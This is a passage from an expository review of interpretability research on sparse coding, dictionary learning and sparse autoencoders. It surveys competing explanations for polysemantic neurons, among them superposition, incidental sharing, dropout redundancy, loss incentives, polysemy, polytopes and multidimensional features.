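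Arora and colleagues compared sparse coding to clustering. If each word could use only one atom, the method would sort the words into separate groups, with the atoms as their centres. Allowing five atoms lets "tie" belong to both the clothing group and the sports group. According to *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017), Arora and colleagues reported that the atoms captured English word senses about as well as a competent non-native speaker, and significantly better than clustering methods.

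Arora and colleagues use the word "superposition" for the weighted sum, but their atoms also outnumber the dimensions of the word vectors, as features do in the later sense of the word. The vector for "tie" always contains all its senses in the same proportions, whereas the active features in a layer of a language model depend on the text, so the model can represent the clothing sense in one sentence and the drawn match in another.

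Several researchers extended the approach over the next few years:

- In 2016 Gabriel Goh, who later co-wrote *Zoom In*, applied the idea of atoms to other kinds of embedding vectors.
- SPINE, a method that Anant Subramanian and colleagues published in 2018, produced sparse word vectors by training an autoencoder to reconstruct ordinary ones. Human judges found the sparse vectors much easier to interpret. *xSense* (2018) reused the method to separate the senses of a word, and treated the autoencoder's learned directions as a counterpart to the atoms of discourse.
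- In 2019 Juexiao Zhang, Yubei Chen, Brian Cheung and Olshausen used dictionary learning to visualise word embeddings.

One example from this line of work splits the vector for "apple" into 0.09 "dessert", 0.11 "organism", 0.16 "fruit", 0.22 "mobile & IT" and 0.42 "other". The first four labels are convincing, but the largest coefficient is for "other", which doesn't identify a specific meaning.

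### One dictionary for all of BERT's layers

Chen and Olshausen also helped extend sparse coding from word vectors to transformers. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model with 12 layers that represents each token with 768 numbers. Researchers usually studied such models by training a small classifier, or probe, to detect some property in their activations. A probe can only detect what a researcher thought to look for, and Yun and colleagues hoped that a learned dictionary would also reveal things nobody expected.

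They learned a single dictionary for all the layers. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, they expected a direction that appeared in one layer to remain in later ones. They did not allow negative coefficients. They set the sparsity penalty λ to 0.27 after trying values from 0.03 to 3. They gave common words such as "the" less weight so that these words would not dominate the dictionary. Training took about two days on one graphics card.

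They averaged each direction's 1,000 largest coefficients in each layer to see where it came into use. Some directions peaked in early layers and mostly represented one sense of a word, while others grew stronger in later layers and represented longer patterns.

Yun and colleagues' most careful test concerned the word "left". In layer 0, one direction responded to the word in all its senses, but by layer 4 its strongest examples were all forms of "leaving". Using texts in which people had marked each word's part of speech, they tested whether the direction's coefficient alone could distinguish the verb from other uses. It scored 96.5 on F1, a measure that combines missed verbs and false alarms, compared with 96.3 for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech and 94.1 for an older tagger. The result is impressive for a direction learned without labels, but it concerns a single word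 and a direction chosen as a good example, and the classifier needed labelled examples to learn how to use the coefficient.

Directions from later layers often represented patterns that linguists would be unlikely to test for. One responded to measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its 200 strongest examples in layers 4 and 6 fitted this pattern, but 64.5 per cent did in layer 8 and 95.5 per cent in layer 10. In layers 4 and 6 it responded to brackets and numbers, so the full pattern seems to develop from simpler ones. Other directions detected any repeated phrase, or the openings of biographies.

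Yun and colleagues also wrote sentences to test their descriptions. They had labelled one direction "consecutive adjectives", and its strongest example described an album as "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". Here is how strongly it responded to altered versions:

| Change to the text | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5 |
| Other positive adjectives | 9.2 |
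| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| First three adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives | 6.2 |
| Most of the adjectives masked | 5.3 |
| An unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

They took this as confirmation, but the direction may respond to opinions at least as much as to strings of adjectives. Using neutral adjectives lowered the coefficient more than removing three of the adjectives did, even though it kept the grammatical pattern intact. Many of the strongest examples also come from reviews.

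The label "male name" is also doubtful, because the 15 examples listed for that direction include a mushroom, *Mutinus elegans*, and a dinosaur, *C. supremus*. The direction may respond to a broader property of names, or it may be polysemantic. Dictionary learning guarantees only that the coefficients are sparse, so people still have to interpret each direction, and they can be as wrong about directions as about neurons.

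The experiments by Yun and colleagues show that information about word senses and phrases can be read along single directions in BERT's activations. They did not test whether BERT uses these directions, for example by changing a coefficient and observing the effect on the model's output.

### Why the two lines of work stayed apart

Circuits research, which grew out of work on vision, could have drawn on this work earlier than it did. Barez and colleagues note that language and vision researchers often treated their studies of network internals as separate fields, even when they asked related questions with similar techniques. Elhage and colleagues likewise describe the work on word embeddings and the work on mixed neurons as developing in parallel.

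Different aims probably contributed. A word embedding has no privileged basis, so researchers did not expect its coordinates to have clear meanings and were not puzzled when they lacked them. Researchers who studied InceptionV1 began with neurons that mostly seemed meaningful and wanted to explain the exceptions. Yun and colleagues were looking for an alternative to probes and did not present their dictionary as a solution to polysemantic neurons.

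The separation was not complete, though, since Goh worked on both subjects and Elhage and colleagues acknowledged Arora's work in 2022. They also wrote that the problem of finding features in superposition was probably most naturally framed mathematically as sparse coding. By then the question was whether sparse coding would find the right features. Work on word vectors and BERT could not settle this because nobody knew what the right features were.

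### A test with known features

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, addressed this question in an interim report in December 2022. Like Elhage and colleagues three months earlier, they used synthetic features. They chose 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space as the features, and generated each vector by adding about five of them, each scaled by a number between 0 and 1. Some features appeared more often than others.

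Instead of the classic alternation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network with one hidden layer. Its encoder computes the coefficients, and its decoder turns them back into a vector:

c = ReLU(Eh + b)

h′ = Dc

The columns of the matrix D are the dictionary directions, each of length one. Training adjusts E, b and D together to minimise ‖h − h′‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. The ReLU ensures that no coefficient is negative.

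A trained encoder finds the coefficients of a new vector in one step, whereas the classic method has to search for them each time. This makes the encoder practical for millions of vectors, but less accurate. In the example of three features in a plane, suppose an encoder always returned 1 for feature 1, whether it occurred alone or with either of the others. Features 2 and 3 would then have to have no effect on that output. But their directions span the whole plane, so no other vector in the plane could affect the output either, and the encoder could not detect feature 1.

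To measure success, the Conjecture team took each true feature, found the learned direction with the highest cosine similarity to it, and averaged these similarities. An average of 1 means that the dictionary contains every true feature. The autoencoder recovered the features almost perfectly for penalty settings between about 0.03 and 0.3. This surprised the team, who had thought it might reconstruct the vectors well without finding the features that produced them. It also recovered the features well with dictionaries between one and eight times as large as the true number of features.

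Autoencoders trained to remove noise from their input, a technique SPINE had also used, recovered the features too. They usually did slightly worse, and the amount of noise had to be set more precisely than the penalty.

The synthetic data were easier than they looked. The team had tried to make some features tend to occur together, but a reader pointed out, and the team agreed, that the procedure related only the features' probabilities, so one feature's presence did not help predict another's. The data also had only two features per dimension, and readers suspected that a real network would have many more, with more interference between them.

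### Choosing the size without knowing the answer

In a real network nobody can compare the dictionary with the true features, so the team looked for other signs that the size and penalty were right. A low reconstruction error was not one of them, because a weak penalty gave a low error and the wrong directions. They found three candidates:

- **Dead units.** Some units in the autoencoder's hidden layer never activate. With the synthetic data, these hardly ever appeared until the dictionary was larger than the true number of features or the penalty was too strong.
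- **A flat stretch in the loss.** Over a certain range of penalties, both parts of the loss stayed nearly constant, and in that range the autoencoder recovered the features well.
- **Agreement between dictionaries.** Two dictionaries that are both large enough should contain the same true features, while one that is too small has to leave some out or merge them. Similarity between a dictionary and larger ones should therefore peak at the right size.

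They then trained autoencoders on the MLP activations of a six-layer, 31-million-parameter language model they had trained on Wikipedia. None of the three signs gave a clear answer. No dead units appeared in the layer they examined most closely, even with the largest dictionaries. There was a flat stretch in the loss but no obvious peak to mark the right size, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different directions.

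Taken at face value, the lack of dead units implied that the model represented more than 100,000 features, or about 400 for each of the 256 dimensions of its residual stream. The team called this evidence very weak and listed other explanations, including noise, too little training and the possibility that the model has no consistent features to find. They also worried that, if large models had as many features per dimension, extracting them might take more compute than training the models. This made training models without superposition look more attractive.

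Sharkey later regretted giving a number, because many readers took it too seriously, and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had needed more training. The team had also mistakenly divided the penalty by the size of the dictionary, so a dictionary eight times as large had a penalty an eighth as strong on each coefficient. This helps explain why larger dictionaries had seemed to need higher penalty settings. It also weakens the estimate of 100,000 features, because a weaker penalty leaves fewer units dead.

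Another problem is that the sparsity penalty shrinks the reconstructed values. One reader illustrated this by reconstructing the number 2 with a loss of (2 − x)² + x, which is smallest at x = 1.5. Sharkey expected autoencoders to underestimate feature strengths for this reason, and also doubted that they find the features that matter most to the network. Autoencoders find directions that are separable in the activations, but the network may not divide up its information the same way.

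In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried again with a far smaller language model, whose MLP layers had 64 neurons (*Minor sparse coding update*). This time the comparison between dictionaries looked much more like the one for synthetic data. Researchers at Anthropic had meanwhile replied to the original report that they were training autoencoders for the same purpose. Within a year, both lines of work had led to papers on sparse autoencoders in language models.

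## Explanations of polysemantic neurons that need no shortage of neurons

Dictionary learning became attractive because the superposition hypothesis implies that networks have too few neurons for their features. But neurons could also become polysemantic in a network with enough of them, and Scherlis and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that polysemanticity has causes other than the one they analysed. Researchers have proposed four main alternatives: features may lie at an angle to the neurons, they may land on the same neuron by chance, noise during training may reward spreading them across neurons, or the loss function may reward ambiguous neurons. Some of these causes would be much easier to deal with than superposition.

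### Features at an angle to the neurons

In the cat-and-car layer, both neurons were polysemantic because two perpendicular features lay diagonally between the neuron axes. A nonlinear activation function should discourage this, since it makes those axes special. Lawrence Chan's 2024 post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that the incentive for features to line up with the axes can be very weak when features are sparse.

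An example shows why. Suppose the cat-and-car layer uses a ReLU, and the next layer reads "cat" as √2 times neuron 2 and "car" as √2 times the difference between neurons 1 and 2:

| Image contains | Neurons after the ReLU | Cat readout | Car readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 0.71, 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| A car | 0.71, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1.41, 0 | 0 | 2 |

The readouts are wrong only when both features are present. If each feature is independently active on 1 per cent of inputs, one input in 10,000 contains both, while about 200 in 10,000 contain at least one. Learning the features therefore reduces the training loss a lot, but aligning them with the neurons reduces it hardly any further. Chan suggests that a penalty on the weights, or the randomness of training, can outweigh such a small gain.

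Chan also trained small networks to compute absolute values or to detect pairs of active features. The networks had enough neurons for a perfect solution in which the features lined up with the neurons, but with many training settings they got stuck at a low, nonzero error. Much wider networks reached zero error, but their neurons were still polysemantic. These checks were informal, and Chan thought superposition probably still causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity in real models.

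Sometimes the computation itself calls for a mixture. A network can multiply two numbers by using

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4,

which needs neurons that respond to x + y and x − y. Someone who varied x and y separately would find that every neuron responds to both, although the problem has only two dimensions. One could reply that x + y and x − y are the real features here. Chan accepts that this is partly a matter of perspective, and that such cases don't explain the clearest examples in language models, where a neuron's triggers seem completely unrelated.

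*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the stronger position that polysemanticity arises because the same point can have different coordinates. On this view, activation functions such as GeLU only partly concentrate meaning in single neurons. The paper's examples come from the image classifier ResNet50, where one neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. However, superposition could also produce these neurons.

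Rotating the axes can distinguish the two explanations. If the features are merely at an angle to the neuron axes, some rotation gives each feature its own axis, which is impossible under superposition. Bau and colleagues found far fewer concept detectors after a random rotation, so the neuron axes must already line up with many features, which is some evidence against a large misalignment.

Elhage and colleagues took it as support for superposition that polysemantic neurons are common in layers whose features are probably rare. But that pattern also fits Chan's argument. The benefit of aligning two features with neurons depends on how often the features occur together, which is p² if each occurs independently with probability p, so the benefit is smaller for rarer features.

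### Features that start on the same neuron

In *Incidental polysemanticity* (2023), Victor Lecomte and colleagues showed that two features can come to share a neuron simply because of the random weights at the start of training. Each neuron begins with a slight response to every feature, and training strengthens the useful responses. If one neuron starts out responding most strongly to both dogs and aeroplanes, it may come to represent both, even while other neurons stay unused.

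Their network resembles the ReLU model of 2022, but has no biases and at least as many hidden dimensions as features. Each input activates exactly one feature, and a penalty discourages large hidden activations. With Wᵢ as the direction of feature i, the loss is

L = Σᵢ [(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁],

where ‖Wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in Wᵢ. Leaving out constant factors, training changes each direction at the rate

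(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)Wᵢ − Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)Wⱼ − λ sign(Wᵢ).

The first term lengthens the direction, the second pushes it away from overlapping ones, and the third shrinks every nonzero weight at the same speed. Together, the first and third terms leave the feature with a nonzero weight on only one neuron. Suppose that λ = 0.06 and a feature has weights of 0.8 and 0.5 on two neurons. The squared length is 0.89, so the first term pushes the weights up at rates of 0.11 × 0.8 = 0.088 and 0.11 × 0.5 = 0.055. The third term pushes both down at 0.06, so the larger weight grows and the smaller one shrinks. As the direction approaches length one, the upward push weakens and more weights shrink to zero, until only one is left.

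In a network with m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting with their largest weight on the same neuron. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so on average about n²/(2m) pairs share a neuron. For 1,000 features and 1,000 neurons, that is about 500 pairs, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Only about half of these collisions last. If both weights have the same sign, the two features interfere, and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the features form an antipodal pair, and nothing in the loss pushes them apart. This leaves about n²/4m polysemantic neurons:

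| Neurons for 256 features | Expected polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|
| 256 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 4 |

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range of widths, and the number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to 1/m, with a constant close to the predicted ¼. The clearest difference from superposition is that accidental sharing should persist, in smaller amounts, until the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features, whereas superposition is unnecessary once there are as many neurons as features.

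This result depends on the penalty, because without it the hidden layer would have no privileged basis. Lecomte and colleagues note that modern networks seldom use such a penalty, and that the privileged axes in these networks mostly have other causes. Their 2024 workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, reports that noise in the neurons can also produce accidental sharing. It presents accidental sharing as an addition to superposition, not a replacement.

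A reader objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together. If they sometimes did, opposite signs would no longer prevent all interference, so there would be an incentive to separate the pair. The reader predicted that polysemanticity would then drop sharply and perhaps disappear. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the assumption matters, but replied that most pairs of unrelated features very rarely occur together. The incentive to separate sparse features would therefore be weak, like the incentive for features to line up with neurons in Chan's argument.

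The toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues provide separate evidence that the course of training matters. Several features were active at once, and networks with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons still reached the same loss. On a harder task, which required the absolute values of the features, the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss, so the others had ended up with polysemantic neurons that did not help them. Chance can lead to a polysemantic solution in more than one way, since most of the polysemantic neurons in the main experiment responded to most of the 512 features, whereas a collision in Lecomte's model puts only two features on a neuron.

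By 2026, researchers had broadly accepted that the mechanism is possible. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) cites it to show that polysemantic neurons can arise without any pressure on capacity, and Shi and colleagues make the same point in their survey. They also describe an experiment by Stevinson and colleagues in which extra width did remove overlap. When a linear bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, the learned directions became perpendicular. This result fits superposition, but a linear bottleneck has no neurons in the strict sense, so the experiment can't show how often features share a neuron.

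### Redundancy and noise

Developers sometimes train networks with dropout, which sets randomly chosen neurons to zero at each training step. A feature that relies on one neuron disappears whenever dropout zeroes that neuron, so training favors spreading the feature over several neurons.

If dropout removes each neuron with probability ½ in a layer with four neurons and two features, a feature with one neuron is lost half the time. If each feature has two neurons of its own, it is lost a quarter of the time. If both features use all four neurons, with directions (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½), each is lost completely only one time in 16, although the two become hard to tell apart when few neurons remain. Every neuron is then polysemantic, even though the directions are perpendicular and there are twice as many neurons as features.

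Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, analysed this trade-off by treating each layer as a noisy channel that passes on a message. If a layer can carry an amount of information C and dropout removes a fraction D of the neurons, a code with no redundancy loses a fraction D at every layer. After N layers, about

C(1 − D)^N

is left. A redundant code lets each layer repair the damage before passing the message on, so the network can keep about C(1 − D) however many layers there are. With 10 per cent dropout and ten layers, the first formula gives 35 per cent of C and the second 90 per cent. Marshall and Kirchner trained a deep network to preserve its input under dropout and found that the information did not decay exponentially, which suggests that it had learned some form of error correction.

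They also trained image autoencoders with different amounts of dropout and measured how much each layer's activations varied along its main directions of variation. In a redundant code, a few directions account for most of the variation. More dropout generally produced this pattern, especially in later layers, and random combinations of neurons then revealed more about the input.

These experiments show that noise makes a network's code more redundant, but not that it makes neurons more polysemantic. Rotating a layer's activations changes which features each neuron responds to, but not the amount of variation along the main directions. The measurements therefore can't distinguish a layer in which every neuron mixes features from one in which each feature has several dedicated neurons. A direct test would count the features each neuron responds to at different noise levels. If redundancy causes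 polysemanticity, reducing the noise should reduce the number of polysemantic neurons, even in layers with more than enough neurons.

Noise can also have the opposite effect. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found that training networks to handle random noise acts like adding three terms to the loss. The trained neurons fired rarely and specialised in features with high variance. This may explain how noise can also lead to accidental sharing. Noise favours representing a feature with a single neuron rather than a combination, and the random starting weights then determine which neuron each feature gets.

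*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review by Bereska and Gavves, lists redundancy caused by noise as an alternative explanation to superposition. Marshall and Kirchner consider the two compatible because they expect superposition whenever a network must represent more features than it has neurons. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) names superposition as the presumed cause of polysemantic neurons, but uses the link between redundancy and dropout to detect inputs unlike those a specialised language model was built for.

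### A loss function that rewards ambiguity

In the one-neuron example by Bricken and colleagues, described earlier, an on-off neuron gives a lower loss when it responds to two of the four features than when it responds to one. The choice of loss function matters a great deal here. The table compares the cross-entropy loss used to train language models with the squared error of the predicted probabilities, first for equally common features and then for a slightly more common A:

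| Frequency of A, B, C and D | The neuron is on for | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | A only | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 25% each | A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 31%, 23%, 23%, 23% | A only | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| 31%, 23%, 23%, 23% | A and B | 0.69 | 0.49 |

Cross-entropy loss is lower for the polysemantic neuron in both cases. Squared error is the same for both neurons when the features are equally common, and lower for the monosemantic neuron when A is more common. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues' view that models trained with squared error need not have the problem, and that such training may even favour neurons with one meaning.

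The difference arises because the cross-entropy loss in this example equals the initial uncertainty about the next token minus the information that the neuron provides. An on-off neuron provides the most information when it is on half the time. A neuron for one rare feature is nearly always off, so it provides little. With 100 equally common features, the cross-entropy loss is 4.55 if the neuron responds to one of them and 3.91 if it responds to 50, while the squared error is 0.98 in both cases.

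Bricken and colleagues found that neurons stayed polysemantic even in their language models where only one neuron was active at a time. They argued that the example explains this too, because the same reasoning applies to the active neuron and the inputs that activate it.

However, the argument does depend on a kind of shortage, because the example has four features and only one neuron. If the model had a neuron for each feature, mixing them would no longer lower the loss. The example shows that neurons can be polysemantic without the network storing every feature in a recoverable form. Because the neuron turns on for either A or B, the model can't tell them apart. In ordinary networks, many neurons are active at once and can together preserve such differences, so the argument is strongest for extremely sparse models.

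Two results from 2026 also connect the training objective to mixed units. In the first, the experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim described earlier, a network shared its 50 neurons among 100 features only when the loss penalised large errors more heavily. Shi and colleagues report that with every higher exponent tested, from 2.5 to 8, the network spread its errors almost evenly across all the features. With an exponent of 4, when the researchers moved one feature's activation pattern onto the neurons of another, the strongest output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested. Neurons were scarce throughout, so the loss determined how the network responded to the shortage.

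*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) analyses the units of sparse autoencoders instead of the neurons of the networks they are used to interpret. It proves that when features often occur together, minimising reconstruction error under a limit on how much the autoencoder may use its units can produce polysemantic units. The features don't have to be correlated, since two independent features that are each active on 70 per cent of inputs occur together on 49 per cent. So squared error does not guarantee that a sparse autoencoder will have monosemantic units, even though it avoids the problem in the one-neuron example.

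### Which explanations would make the problem easier

Polysemanticity would be easiest to resolve if the features were only at an angle to the neurons. A researcher would need to find just one rotation, and there would be no more features than neurons. Methods for disentangling representations might work in this case, since they usually assume fewer underlying factors than dimensions. Chan warns that researchers sometimes propose these methods as solutions to superposition, when they would solve only this easier problem.

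Accidental sharing might be easy to prevent but harder to undo. In Lecomte's model, no rotation can separate two features on the same neuron, because they point in opposite directions along one line. Dictionary learning with non-negative coefficients could still give each feature its own direction. Adding neurons could also reduce sharing, but 10,000 features would need around 100 million neurons before collisions became unlikely.

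Starting training from better initial values could take far fewer resources. Jermyn and colleagues obtained highly monosemantic networks by starting with negative biases, although in the absolute-value task this worked only with a high learning rate or a weaker penalty on the weights. For a network that has already been trained, Lecomte and colleagues suggest copying a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing training. Each copy might then specialise in one feature. They left open whether accidental sharing can be distinguished from superposition by examining only the finished network.

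If redundancy causes polysemanticity, the difficulty of interpreting a network depends on the code it learns. A rotation would be enough to decode the four-neuron example above, and training with less noise might prevent the mixing. But Marshall and Kirchner suspect that the codes their networks learn are not entirely linear. They also describe a task for which no fast algorithm could decode the most efficient code, given standard assumptions from cryptography. That code would be harder to interpret than superposition in the toy models, where features at least correspond to directions.

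Features are hardest to recover after training if the loss-function explanation is correct. If a model merged two features because ambiguity lowers its loss, its activations don't contain the distinction between them, so neither a rotation nor a larger dictionary can recover it. Changing the loss might prevent the merging, but cross-entropy rewards a language model for assigning accurate probabilities to the next token.

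## Explanations that doubt the inputs are unrelated or that features are directions

Most of the explanations so far assume that a polysemantic neuron's triggers are unrelated and that each feature has a direction. Some researchers doubt the first assumption because people may misjudge what the triggers have in common. Others doubt the second and look for a different unit, or argue that some of what a network does involves no features at all.

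### Patterns that change with the text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections of text through BERT to find the ones that most activated each neuron in the final layer. The top sentences for neuron 221 from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date, and those from novels showed someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had used only one collection would have thought the neuron had a single clear meaning.

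To see how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how they had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82 per cent of the sets for a random direction, and 14 per cent of the sets drawn at random. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of the activation space. As with images, the top examples for almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own part of the space. Suppose a collection of questions has clusters at (3, 2) for songs and (1, −1) for cooking, while a collection of articles has clusters at (3, −2) for battles and (0, 1) for rivers. Along the direction (1, 0), the top sentences are about songs in the first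 collection and battles in the second, though the direction represents neither. Annotators also contributed to the illusion, because some found patterns almost three times as often as others.

Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the 768 coordinates of BERT's residual stream. The residual stream has no privileged basis by design, so it is unsurprising that these coordinates were no easier to interpret than random directions. The result might differ for MLP neurons.

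Some directions did keep their meaning across collections. For each of 915 common words, the researchers checked whether its frequency rose or fell steadily across five bands of a neuron's activation. Within a single collection, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of word-neuron pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for 1.9 per cent of pairs, compared with about one in 13 million expected by chance if the collections were independent.

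Even if the illusion is widespread, it barely weakens the superposition hypothesis. Superposition is a property of feature directions, so mislabelled neurons don't count against it. The illusion does weaken the evidence from top examples, including evidence that a neuron or a learned direction has only one meaning.

### One word with several senses

In language models, some triggers may seem unrelated only because one word has several senses. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about loans and in texts about rivers looks polysemantic to someone who labels the senses, but it may simply detect the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* measures this effect by comparing pairs of sentences of four kinds:

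| | Same sense | Different sense |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (loans) and "bank" (loans) | "bank" (loans) and "bank" (river) |
| **Different word** | "bank" (loans) and "lender" | "bank" (loans) and "kick" |

The test used 407 nouns and verbs from a corpus in which people had marked the sense of each word. For each pair, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between the MLP activations at the two words. If M is the average similarity for one kind of pair, the share due to the word's form is

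R = (M[same word, different sense] − M[different word, same sense]) / (M[same word, same sense] − M[different word, different sense]).

A positive R means that sharing a word makes activations more similar than sharing a meaning does. R was positive in all nine models tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for different words with the same sense. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.735 in the first layer to 0.290 in the last. If a shared word adds w to the similarity and a shared sense adds s, then R = (w − s)/(w + s), so the shared word accounts for about 87 per cent of the combined effect in the first layer and just under 65 per cent in the last.

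Much of this is hard to avoid. GPT-2 receives the same input vector for every sense of "bank", and the input vectors alone give an R of 0.713. The first layer raises R only slightly, and later layers lower it as the model distinguishes between the senses.

The effect on counts of polysemantic neurons is also modest. About 57 per cent of the pairs of inputs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons shared a word, but all the test words had several senses. When the researchers corrected a standard score to account for neurons that detect word forms, only 6.5 per cent of the flagged neurons stopped counting as polysemantic in one middle layer of GPT-2, and 10.4 per cent on average across layers. They call this a lower bound because they corrected for only the 50 strongest detectors of each word.

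The paper reports the same problem in sparse autoencoders, where 18 to 36 per cent of the units active for these words did not distinguish their senses. A dictionary four times as large made little difference. In the most striking example, one unit responded about equally to both senses of 232 different words and was active on 47.5 per cent of all inputs. This example is less convincing because a unit that responds to so many words cannot be detecting the form of any one of them.

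The researchers do not deny that superposition exists. Word detectors might add to the pressure that causes it, because a model that represents the word "bank" as well as its two senses has three features to store instead of two. The argument also cannot explain polysemantic neurons in image classifiers, which receive no words.

### Concepts without names

Another possibility is that a neuron has one meaning that people fail to recognise. For example, someone who has never learned thermodynamics might study a neuron that tracks the entropy of a gas. The neuron would respond when the gas gets warmer and when two gases at the same temperature mix. The observer would list these as unrelated triggers, although entropy explains both. The neuron for vertical rails that Mu and Andreas described is a simpler case.

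One can always invent a concept that covers everything that activates a neuron, so the claim that these inputs are related needs a test. A real concept should predict which new inputs will activate the neuron and help explain how later layers use its signal. For 4e:55, the generated images are evidence against a hidden concept, but they don't rule one out.

If most polysemantic neurons were like the entropy neuron, the observation that superposition was meant to explain would have a different explanation. Superposition would still have some support, because the car circuit in InceptionV1 spreads a familiar concept over neurons for other familiar concepts. The network would still not be easy to interpret, because a dictionary could recover the direction for entropy perfectly and the observer could still have no name for it.

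### Regions instead of directions

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, accepted that neurons are polysemantic but doubted that directions solve the problem. If a feature is a direction, scaling up an activation vector should make the feature stronger without changing what it means. But when they scaled up InceptionV1's activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah.

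A small example shows how this can happen. Let s be the length of the activation vector, and suppose that later layers compute

cougar score = s,  cheetah score = 3 · ReLU(s − 1).

At s = 1 the scores are 1 and 0, so the answer is "cougar". At s = 2 they are 2 and 3, so the answer is "cheetah". The direction is the same, but a neuron that was off at the shorter length is now on.

Each ReLU neuron in the next layer divides the activation space with a flat boundary between the side where it is on and the side where it is off. Two neurons can make four regions, and N neurons can make up to 2^N. Neurons in later layers add boundaries that bend where they meet earlier ones. The resulting regions are called polytopes. Within a polytope, the set of active neurons is fixed, so the rest of the network only computes weighted sums and adds constants. A list of ones and zeros recording which neurons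 are on identifies each polytope. Neighbouring polytopes usually differ by one neuron, so the network treats inputs in them similarly. Black and colleagues proposed that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes, and tested three predictions.

They first predicted that small parts of the space would have one meaning even where neurons had several. They grouped activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 by similarity, and most groups had one recognisable theme, such as a kind of animal or strings of DNA. Grouping the on-off lists worked too. But the directions they found in the same networks with a standard method also mostly had one meaning, which favours the view they were trying to improve on.

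They also predicted more boundaries between unlike inputs. For pairs of images, they counted the neurons that were on for one image and off for the other, then divided the count by the distance between the activation vectors. Boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but far too consistent to be chance. It grew in layers closer to the output and did not appear in an untrained network.

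Their last prediction, that a direction would change its meaning where boundaries are dense, was only partly right. Boundaries were densest about halfway between an image's activation vector and zero. When the researchers lengthened the vector, the predicted class often changed where there were few boundaries. Similarly, in the cougar example, the neuron switches on at s = 1 but the answer changes only at s = 1.5.

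Black and colleagues were unsure whether describing a network by its regions was worth the added difficulty. Regions describe a ReLU network exactly, but there are exponentially many of them, and nobody had shown how to break them into parts that people can understand separately. The smooth activation functions and attention layers of transformers make this kind of description even harder.

Under the polytope lens, superposition would still exist, but solving it would be less useful. Each combination of active features produces its own interference and may switch on a different set of neurons, so even researchers with a complete list of feature directions would often have to run the network to find out which neurons switch on. Black and colleagues still considered finding the feature directions a crucial step, and a month later three of them published the Conjecture report on sparse autoencoders.

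### Features with more than one dimension

A direction can represent only one number, but some properties seem to need more. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for multidimensional features that cannot be split up. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates divides it into parts that either vary independently or are never active together. For example, a place's position might split into latitude and longitude. A circle does not split this way because, however the axes are turned, knowing a point's position along one leaves at most two possibilities for the other.

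They found such features with sparse autoencoders. To reconstruct points around a circle with few active units, an autoencoder tends to learn many directions that each cover a small arc. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped directions with high cosine similarity and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the reconstructions from one group formed a circle of the days of the week in calendar order. Those from other groups formed circles of the months and of the years of the twentieth century.

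A model may have a circle in its activations without using it in its calculations, so the researchers tested larger models on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. They then moved its activation to the point on the circle for a different starting day and set everything else in that activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. GPT-2 answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, although its activations also contained a circle.

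Engels and colleagues revised the superposition hypothesis instead of rejecting it. In their version, an activation vector is still a sum of many sparse features, but each feature may occupy a small multidimensional space, nearly perpendicular to those of the other features. This makes features harder to count, because many directions in a dictionary may belong to one circular feature. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable multidimensional features, and did not know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

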